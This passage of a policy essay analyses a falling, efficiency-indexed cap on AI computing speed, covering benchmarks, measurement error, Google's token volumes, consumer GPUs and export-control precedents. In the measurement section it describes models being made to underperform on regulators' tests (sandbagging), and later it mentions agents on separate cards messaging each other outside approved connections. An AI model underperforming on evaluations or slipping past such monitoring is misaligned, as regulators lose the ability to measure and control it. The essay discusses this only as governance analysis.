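Nobody appears to have proposed this full procedure for a rate cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a plan for pausing large training runs. It suggests that regulators adjust the training threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. It leaves open which tests to use and recommends a substantial safety margin because tests are imprecise. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*,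 a law review article, describes a related idea in which the law would set a limit of, say, 10^25 FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute", much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation. It adds that there is no agreed way to calculate such a figure.

### Parts that already exist

MLPerf Inference, the industry's set of speed tests, already has rules for comparing systems on fixed tasks. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the tests, describes two divisions. In the closed division, every participant must run a model equivalent to the reference. In the open division, participants perform the same task but may change the model and even the quality target. Neither fits an indexed cap. The closed division measures gains from better serving software and chips, but not from smaller models or shorter answers. In the open division, a participant could become faster by accepting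 worse results. The regulator would need to fix the quality target and let participants choose the model. It could still require participants to submit their code, a description of their system and detailed logs of each run, as MLPerf does.

Statisticians face the same choice when they measure inflation. A matched-model index follows the price of each product while it is on sale, whereas a hedonic index estimates how prices depend on quality and compares products of equal quality. Zhu cites research finding that the official matched-model index understated the fall in microprocessor prices, because existing chips kept their list prices while better chips arrived at similar ones. Zhu finds the same gap between the two methods in AI prices. A regulator who tested only the frozen reference model would likewise understate efficiency gains and leave the cap too high.

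Some legal limits already adjust automatically. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a dollar threshold in American consumer credit law, which the government changes every year in line with a consumer price index.

To compare models across many tests, the regulator could use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining the scores from different tests into one number. Zhu's capability scale does the same job with this formula, leaving out random error:

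log-odds of the score = discrimination × (capability − difficulty)

Each test has its own difficulty and its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. On a test two units harder, the better model scores 27%. Once enough models have taken both tests, the regulator can place a new model on the scale after it has taken only one of them, and can therefore retire a test without starting the scale again.

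AI companies have used a similar measure called effective compute, which is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach a model's performance without any improvement in algorithms. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite early safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that used it to decide which versions of a model to test for dangerous abilities. These policies have since changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rewrote its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports.

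Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute yet, because there was no standard method and outsiders had too little access to the models. An indexed cap would be somewhat easier to administer, because the regulator would have to calculate a figure only for the most efficient models at a single level of performance, not for every model on the market.

### Where the measurement can go wrong

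Leaked tests would make the cap fall too far, because a small model trained on the questions could match the reference score without having the same ability. Chance could also make the cap fall too far. Suppose the test has 200 questions, the reference score is 70%, and a model that uses less compute would average 67% over many such tests. It would still pass about one time in five. If ten developers submit models of this quality, the probability that at least one passes is about 90%. The regulator could avoid most of these errors by retesting the apparent winner on new, secret questions.

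Saturation, when most models get nearly everything right, causes less trouble here than in ordinary benchmarks. It doesn't matter if the best models score 99%, as long as the reference score is well below that. But if the reference model scores 98%, the remaining differences may depend mostly on faulty questions.

An indexed cap depends only on whether a model is at least as good as the reference, so it avoids the trouble that distances between models caused for Zhu's price index. Mistakes would still occur among models close to the reference, and one mistake about a very cheap model could set the cap for everyone.

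Developers can also bias the result in the other direction by hiding their best methods. An operator at the cap doesn't want anyone to know that it can match the reference model with a fifth of the computation. If the regulator tests its models, the operator can make them underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing efficiency figures could reveal a company's methods and intensify competition, so the regulator would probably have to keep individual results secret.

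Not every company has this incentive. A small developer far below the cap could gain from submitting the most efficient model it can build, because a tighter cap would restrict its largest rivals. A prize for the lowest C(t) would strengthen that motive, but it would also pay people to find the efficiency gains that loosen the cap and to train models for the test. Even with a prize, the regulator would know only the lowest rate that anyone had shown it. The true minimum could be lower, so without leaks or lucky scores, the cap would tend to be too loose.

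The choice of reference score also has a large effect. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated, for several accuracy levels, how quickly the computation needed to train an image classifier fell. The last column gives its halving times as yearly factors.

| Accuracy | Time for the computation to halve | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0 times |
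| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 times |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 times |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 times |

The last row can't describe real long-term progress. Presumably only a few recent models had reached 88%, so a small difference between them became enormous when extrapolated to a full year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of the same problem in its own estimates, where a careless calculation could turn a fivefold gain in one month into an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. An indexed cap avoids this particular error because the regulator applies the ratio it measured and never extrapolates it to a longer period.

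But the other rows show a real difference, and the price studies found a much larger one for language models. Suppose the computation needed at the reference level falls 3-fold per year, while the computation needed for a more advanced ability falls 10-fold. After two years the index has cut the cap to a ninth, but operators can do 11 times as much of the advanced work as at the start. The cap could also fall faster than the computation needed for more dangerous work, for example if distillation made it much easier to match the reference on school mathematics without helping with research.

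Finally, the new cap lags behind the discovery that prompts it, because somebody has to turn the discovery into a working model, the regulator has to test it, and operators need notice. If this takes six months and efficiency triples each year, operators can always do about 1.7 times as much work as intended. The main advantage of an index is that this excess doesn't compound from year to year, unlike the error from a wrong estimate of g in a schedule. The regulator could offset the excess by lowering the cap an extra 1.7-fold in advance, but this assumes that the past year's rate of progress continues.

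### Using several tasks and replacing the reference

A basket of tasks makes the cap less dependent on any one test. Suppose a regulator's basket has three kinds of work, and in a year the computation needed falls 2-fold for science questions, 5-fold for programming problems and 20-fold for long projects with software tools. The regulator then has to choose how to combine the ratios of new to old computation, which are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05.

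| Rule | Combined ratio | New cap, starting from 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| Middle value | 0.20 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| Lowest value | 0.05 | 5.0 × 10^18 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratios. If a leak makes one ratio look ten times too low, the cap ends up 2.2 times too low with three tasks, but only 1.3 times too low with ten. Using the lowest ratio instead keeps every kind of work in the basket at or below its starting level, which is closest to the purpose of Aguirre's cap, but it lets a single bad test determine the result. A basket weighted toward long projects would be a compromise, but long projects are the most expensive to test, and each extra task adds to the cost of testing every candidate.

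The regulator would also have to replace the reference model occasionally. After a few years, almost any model may match it, and further savings at that level say little about the systems that worry regulators. Statistical agencies deal with similar changes by linking an old series to a new one, and the same method works here. On the day of the change, the regulator measures the lowest computing rate for the new reference, keeps the cap where it is and applies the new ratio from then on:

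cap(t) = cap at the change × C_new(t) / C_new at the change

Suppose the cap is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s and the new, stronger reference model needs 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If that requirement falls to 10^16 FLOP/s within a year, the cap falls to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Each link adds a measurement error. If the errors are independent and typically 20%, they combine to about 45% after five links. The timing of the replacements probably matters more. Under an installed-capacity cap, g is perhaps 10 to 20 for the newest abilities but at most 1.3 for familiar ones. A regulator who chose the newest model as the reference every year would therefore keep cutting the cap tenfold or more, while one who kept the first reference indefinitely might soon cut it by less than a quarter. Companies would have good reason to lobby over the choice, so the law should probably set in advance when the reference is replaced and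 how the new one is chosen.

### Why not limit capability directly?

If a regulator can measure capability well enough to adjust the cap, it could seemingly drop the cap and prohibit dangerous capabilities instead. Computation is only a proxy for capability, and regulating capability directly would remove the need to keep correcting the proxy.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that limits on capability would be ideal, but argues that nobody knows what an AI system can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. A developer can calculate a training run's computation before the run begins, so the developer is also less likely to cross a limit on computation by accident.

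MIRI makes this argument about training, and it is weaker for a rate cap because the cap applies to models that already exist. A regulator could in principle test each finished model on a small cluster before allowing anyone to run it at scale. But the test could miss abilities that appear only when thousands of copies work together or when one copy reasons for a very long time. An inspector can, however, check a cluster's speed before any model runs on it.

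The two uses of testing also require different evidence. To enforce a direct limit, the regulator has to show that a new system lacks a dangerous ability. Heim and Koessler point out that proving an absence is especially hard, since a different prompt may bring the ability out and the developer may have hidden it. To adjust an indexed cap, the regulator only has to measure how little computation current methods need to do something an older, well-studied model could already do. For their training threshold, Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger for a pause because nobody can test for unknown dangers, but they consider tests useful for adjusting a limit on computation.

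So the objection doesn't defeat the indexed cap, but it shows that the cap can't replace direct tests. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a model that runs on a hundred chips, the cap wouldn't cover that model under any plausible index, and the regulator would need a separate power to prohibit it. The European Union's AI Act has a provision of this kind, which lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if the developer used less computation than the threshold.

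### How good a proxy computation is

Hooker argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold. Governments have never justified the particular numbers they chose, and researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it. The essay's examples include Aya 23, an open model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. The essay concerns training, but this comparison applies directly to a rate cap because, at two operations per parameter per token, Aya 23 produces 22 times as many tokens as BLOOM from the same computation.

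Heim and Koessler accept that computation is a crude proxy but think Hooker overlooks what thresholds are for. In their view, a threshold should be an initial filter that helps regulators choose which models to examine. For that purpose, it has practical advantages over tests. A developer can calculate a model's computation easily and in advance, a company that rents out chips can confirm the figure, and a developer who uses less computation to avoid the rules generally gets a less capable model.

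This defence applies better to Aguirre's reporting level than to his cap. Heim and Koessler write that computation alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and a cap goes further by prohibiting systems outright. They allow precautionary measures based on computation, provided regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Aguirre's plan includes a mechanism for raising the cap, so it could meet that condition, but only if the international agency used that mechanism.

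An indexed cap addresses the part of Hooker's criticism about the relationship changing over time, but not the part about differences between systems at any one time. An operator running the most efficient model available faces the same limit as one whose model needs ten times as much computation for the same work. The index follows the more efficient model, so the second operator loses output with every cut.

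Recent developments have weakened the case for training thresholds more than the case for a rate cap, because operators can get around a training threshold by using more computation when running a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a threshold that included this computation would be harder to apply, since it would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. A rate cap already applies to use. The same paper notes that extra computation eventually stops helping, and that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might not be able to make good use of most of it. Computing speed is therefore a poor guide to the capability of a single copy of an old model, though it still limits how many copies an operator can run.

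### Thresholds relative to the largest model

Another way to keep a threshold up to date is to define it relative to current models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models various training thresholds would cover. In their median projection, 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. The number rises faster every year, which could overwhelm regulators and burden many smaller developers. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expect it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

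Hooker similarly proposes that regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by several measures of risk. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a comparable way, as an income below 60% of the median.

These rules keep the regulator's workload steady, but they don't hold capability constant. Heim and Koessler estimate that training computation grows about fourfold per year. At that rate, the rules would stop covering new models similar to one at the bottom of the covered range within a year, even though the new models are no less capable. That makes sense if society has learned to deal with such models in the meantime. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, the threshold should fall rather than rise.

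A relative threshold also doesn't work as a prohibition. If nobody could run a system faster than a tenth of the speed of the fastest one, the fastest system's operator would have to slow it down tenfold, which would lower the limit tenfold and require another slowdown. Setting the limit at the speed of the fastest current system would stop this spiral, but efficiency gains would then loosen the limit like any other fixed cap.

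It could still be useful for deciding who has to report. Aguirre's reporting level is 1% of his cap, and a law could state it as that percentage, so that it would fall to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s when the cap fell to 2 × 10^19. But the number of operators who report would probably not stay as steady as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, which assumes that the largest training runs keep growing. Under a cap, the largest systems can't get faster, but smaller operators can keep buying chips, so more and more of them would cross the reporting level.

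## What a falling cap would do to commercial services and personal devices

Google may already exceed Aguirre's starting cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. That is about 1.2 × 10^9 tokens per second, which would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s on a model with 100 billion active parameters.

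The parameter count is a guess, because Google doesn't publish it. Small models may well write many of the summaries in Google's search results, and if its models use 10 billion parameters per token on average, the total is only a quarter of the cap. Reusing stored results as often as DeepSeek does would lower the first estimate to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But demand in the busiest hours is higher than the monthly average, and at 30% utilization Google would need hardware rated at 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

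### What counts as one system

These uncertainties matter much less than the legal definition of a system. The table assumes 2 × 10^11 operations per token throughout. Its second row covers Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use Google's models. The APIs processed nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in October 2026, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). The next three rows use Pichai's figures.

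| What the law treats as one system | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of starting cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google products | 1.2 × 10^9 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 240% |
| Google's model APIs | 5.3 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 110% |
| Google's internal AI tools for developers | 3.5 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^18 | 7% |
| A company that uses a trillion tokens a day | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2% |
| A customer that uses a trillion tokens a year | 3.2 × 10^4 | 6.3 × 10^15 | 0.006% |
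| One conversation at 100 tokens per second | 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.00002% |

If the cap applied to each customer separately, even the heaviest users would start far below it. Over 375 Google Cloud customers each used more than a trillion tokens in a year, and a customer using one trillion would need about 1/16,000 of the cap.

The internal tools may deserve the most attention. Google's developers used half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and over three trillion a day in May, and Pichai says this use helped improve the company's newest model. That is a mild form of the process Aguirre wants to prevent. If a regulator counted these tools as one system, they would reach the starting cap after fewer than four more doublings in use.

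A cap lowered just enough to offset efficiency gains wouldn't restrict a service with constant traffic, as long as the service adopted those gains. But Google's traffic grew almost sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If it grew sevenfold again while the cap and the operations per token fell by the same proportion, Google would need 17 systems at the cap instead of three. Splitting chat traffic across more systems would reduce efficiency only slightly, because conversations are independent and each system would still have more than enough requests to fill its batches.

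A cap on each company's total would cost far more. At g = 3, it would fall to the equivalent of about 410 H100s after five years, while Google planned to spend $180 to $190 billion on infrastructure and other capital goods in 2026 alone. Customers would have to move to many small providers. Computing power is already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by the blogger mithils3, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 4 × 10^9 tokens per second for all the world's AI inference. On the same assumption about model size, eight systems at the starting cap could supply all of it.

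### When the cap reaches a personal device

A falling cap eventually meets the rising speed of ordinary computers. If h is the factor by which a device's speed grows each year, the two are equal when

cap(0) / g^t = device speed(0) × h^t

Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(cap(0) / device speed(0)) / (ln g + ln h)

At g = 3, a cap that starts at 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10.5 years to fall to the speed of a device that initially performs 10^15 operations per second, if devices never get faster (h = 1). If devices get 1.4 times faster each year (h = 1.4), it would take 8 years.

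The higher value comes from older data. Epoch AI found that between 2006 and 2021, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years (1.4-fold growth per year) for graphics chips typical of machine learning research and every 2.95 years (1.26-fold growth per year) for the fastest chips. If buyers keep paying the same price for a device, its speed grows at these same rates.

The table gives crossing times at g = 3 for recent devices, using the manufacturers' advertised speeds.

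| Device | Operations per second | Number format | Model it can run | Years, h = 1 | Years, h = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Apple A18 Pro chip) | 3.5 × 10^13 | 8-bit integer | about 3 billion parameters | 13.5 | 10.4 |
| Laptop (Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite) | 8 × 10^13 | 8-bit integer | gpt-oss-20B | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| Desktop AI computer (NVIDIA DGX Spark) | 10^15 | 4-bit floating-point | gpt-oss-120B | 10.5 | 8.0 |
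| Gaming card (NVIDIA RTX 5090) | 3.4 × 10^15 | 4-bit floating-point | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The phone and laptop figures cover only the part of the chip built for AI. NVIDIA's figures assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications because the weights are zero. Without that shortcut, and with 16-bit numbers, the RTX 5090 performs about 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second, a sixteenth of NVIDIA's figure. Using this lower rate postpones the crossing by only about two and a half years at h = 1, to 11.9 years. At h = 1.4, the crossing comes after 9.1 years.

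The crossing time is much more sensitive to g. For the desktop computer with h = 1, it falls from almost 20 years at g = 1.8 to 5 years at g = 10. h also depends on the number format. From the RTX 4090 of 2022 to the RTX 5090 of 2025, 16-bit speed rose about 1.1-fold per year, while speed in the lowest precision each card supports rose about 1.5-fold per year.

A performed-operations cap would reach personal devices later. A 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, and the RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes per second from memory, so the card can generate at most about 110 tokens per second for one user. This takes 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At g = 2, the cap would take about 24 years to fall that far. An owner who ran many copies in parallel, or had the model read long documents, would use much more of the card's rated speed and reach the cap sooner.

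### How soon consumer hardware catches up

Under a perfectly set installed-capacity schedule, the crossing is troubling because better software and faster chips will by then let one device do as much work as the largest legal system could on the first day. Operators may never achieve efficiency gains that large, and one person at a desk can't use the large batches that let a data centre use its chips fully. But Byrnes thinks a single gaming computer could probably run a human-level AI scientist.

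Home computers become able to handle single tasks much sooner. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Judging by this test, the card could answer one person's questions about as well as o1, though it could not serve o1's millions of users.

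Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For open models of all sizes, *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag behind closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI used its capability index to put that lag at an average of four months since January 2026. The largest open models don't fit on a gaming card, though. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, who promotes running AI locally, predicts that by late 2027 a model on one RTX 5090 will match the large open model GLM-5.2. Even if he is a few years too optimistic, that would happen well before a threefold schedule made the card illegal.

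### How export limits dealt with ordinary computers

The closest precedent for a speed limit on computers is American export control. In the 1990s, the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export fast ones to countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines soon reached the limits. In 1999, Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer that the government had classed as a weapon.

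The government responded by raising the limits. For civilian buyers in those countries, the licensing level rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. This was a 27-fold rise in six years, or about 1.7-fold per year. Congress had tried to slow such changes by requiring the president to report them and then wait, at first for 180 days.

In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP):

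APP = sum over all processors of weight × 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers, and 0.3 for others. The limit started at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second and reached 29 trillion by the end of 2018. Because APP counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, it barely reflects AI performance. An RTX 5090 performs about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a tiny fraction of its speed at 4 bits.

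Newer controls on AI chips therefore use a different measure, which multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per operation. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, as it might under Aguirre's conversion factors. The October 2023 rules covered some data-centre chips with scores of 1,600 or more, but gaming cards only at 4,800 or more, equivalent to 3 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. The RTX 5090 scores about 6,700. NVIDIA made the RTX 5090 D for China, and its advertised AI speed gives it a score of about 4,750.

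Export limits are an imperfect comparison because they restrict foreign buyers but not domestic use. A cap that outlawed computers people already had at home would probably meet more resistance. The MTOPS limits also had to rise only as fast as hardware improved, whereas a falling cap would tighten while hardware got faster. If governments gave way again when the cap reached popular machines, the cap would stop falling just as small systems became powerful.

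### Floors, exemptions and safe harbours

A legislator could avoid that conflict by setting a floor for the cap. The table shows when a cap that falls threefold per year would reach various floors, and when a gaming card would exceed them if its 16-bit speed grew 1.4-fold per year from 2.1 × 10^14.

| Floor (FLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s | Cap reaches the floor | Gaming card reaches the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
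| 10^18 | 1,000 | 4.2 years | 25 years |
| 10^17 | 100 | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 10^16 | 10 | 8.4 years | 11.5 years |
| 10^15 | 1 | 10.5 years | 4.6 years |

A floor of 10^15 would not protect gaming cards, which would pass it years before the cap fell that far. A floor of 10^16 would protect them for over a decade. But once the cap reaches its floor, it becomes a fixed cap again, and at g = 3 the work possible under it would grow 27-fold in the next three years. A regulator could instead tie the floor to the fastest gaming card on sale, but then manufacturers could raise the floor by selling faster cards.

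The floor would also have to apply to whole systems rather than single devices. Otherwise an operator could connect a thousand individually legal gaming cards. Aguirre's lists of approved connections would prevent that, but they wouldn't necessarily stop agents on separate cards from sending each other text, which needs very little bandwidth.

Exemptions for narrow uses would help services whose efficiency improves more slowly than the schedule assumes, such as those that process video. mithils3 estimates that a humanoid robot with human-like sight and touch would take in about 3 million tokens per second. Even a model with only a billion active parameters would need 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s to process them, so a threefold schedule would prohibit the robot after nine years if its software hadn't improved. This workload is hypothetical, and a practical robot would probably discard most of what its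 cameras record.

Narrowness is hard to enforce, however, because a chip that runs a medical program can also run a general model, so an inspector would have to check the software as well as the hardware. Some narrow tasks also need broad knowledge, and Aguirre gives self-driving cars as an example. He expects developers with a fixed budget to spend perhaps half of it on general training and the rest on one field, which would make the boundary less clear. Narrow systems can also be harmful, and he suggests stricter rules for an expert virology system even if it can do nothing else.

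Aguirre's safe harbours protect developers from strict liability if their systems are weak, narrow, passive, demonstrably safe or at least ten times below the caps. They don't permit anyone to exceed the cap. If the safe harbour's computing threshold fell with the cap, then at g = 3 and h = 1.4 a gaming card would lose that protection after about 7.5 years and be prohibited after 9.1 years. A reporting level fixed at 1% of the cap would cover the card after about 6 years. Aguirre says in a footnote that his rules apply to those who create, provide or host models, not to end users. Someone who runs an open model at home is both host and end user, so the law would have to specify whether the rules apply to them.

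### Cost, privacy and the size of the regulated group

Critics can object that such a scheme makes AI more expensive and gives governments too much power over private computing. Aguirre concedes part of this. He expects resistance over privacy and surveillance whatever guarantees it includes, and writes that at the national level the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". Under his plan, chips could report their location, and a government that controlled the licences could switch off the models of a political opponent or a foreign company.

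He replies that only a few large companies and fairly large clusters would face requirements. AI chips are much faster than most consumer hardware, so most people would hardly notice. Oversight could rely on telemetry without access to data or models, and anyone could inspect the monitoring software to confirm that it records nothing else. He also considers government control of computation safer than a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

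This reply is persuasive when the cap is 10^20 FLOP/s, the combined 16-bit speed of almost 500,000 gaming cards. But after five years at g = 3 and h = 1.4, about 360 new cards would reach the cap. Aguirre acknowledges that faster hardware alone would eventually bring single chips under the scheme, but a falling cap makes the regulated group grow much faster.

Enforcement would probably fail before the cap reached anyone's home. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and a cap that fell threefold per year would reach that size after eight years. The institute's proposal can more easily exempt hobbyists because it limits total training computation. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, and an RTX 5090 running constantly at its full 16-bit speed would take about a year and a half to perform that much computation.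 An installed-capacity rate cap has no such margin, because the owner of a card that is too fast would break the rule as soon as they ran a model on it.

### A capable system below the floor

Suppose that an open model can help design a biological weapon and runs on one gaming card. A cap with a floor permits this use, and a cap without one can prevent it only by making the card illegal. That would also ban every harmless use of the card, and inspectors would have to look for such cards in private homes.

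A floor would still limit how many copies of a model a single system can run, but the limit would be high. At 7 tokens per second, Aguirre's figure for human pace, 10^16 FLOP/s is enough for about 22,000 copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, ignoring attention. That may be acceptable if the model is only a useful assistant, but if it can do AI research as well as a human expert, the copies would outnumber the technical staff of the leading AI companies, which MIRI puts at about 5,000.

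Raising or lowering the floor can't solve this problem, so a government would need a separate power to prohibit models, as it would under an indexed cap. Aguirre already calls for strong restrictions on publishing powerful models, since users can probably remove any built-in safeguards. These restrictions must be in place before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, governments would have about that long to stop a dangerous ability from reaching home computers after it first appeared in a data centre.
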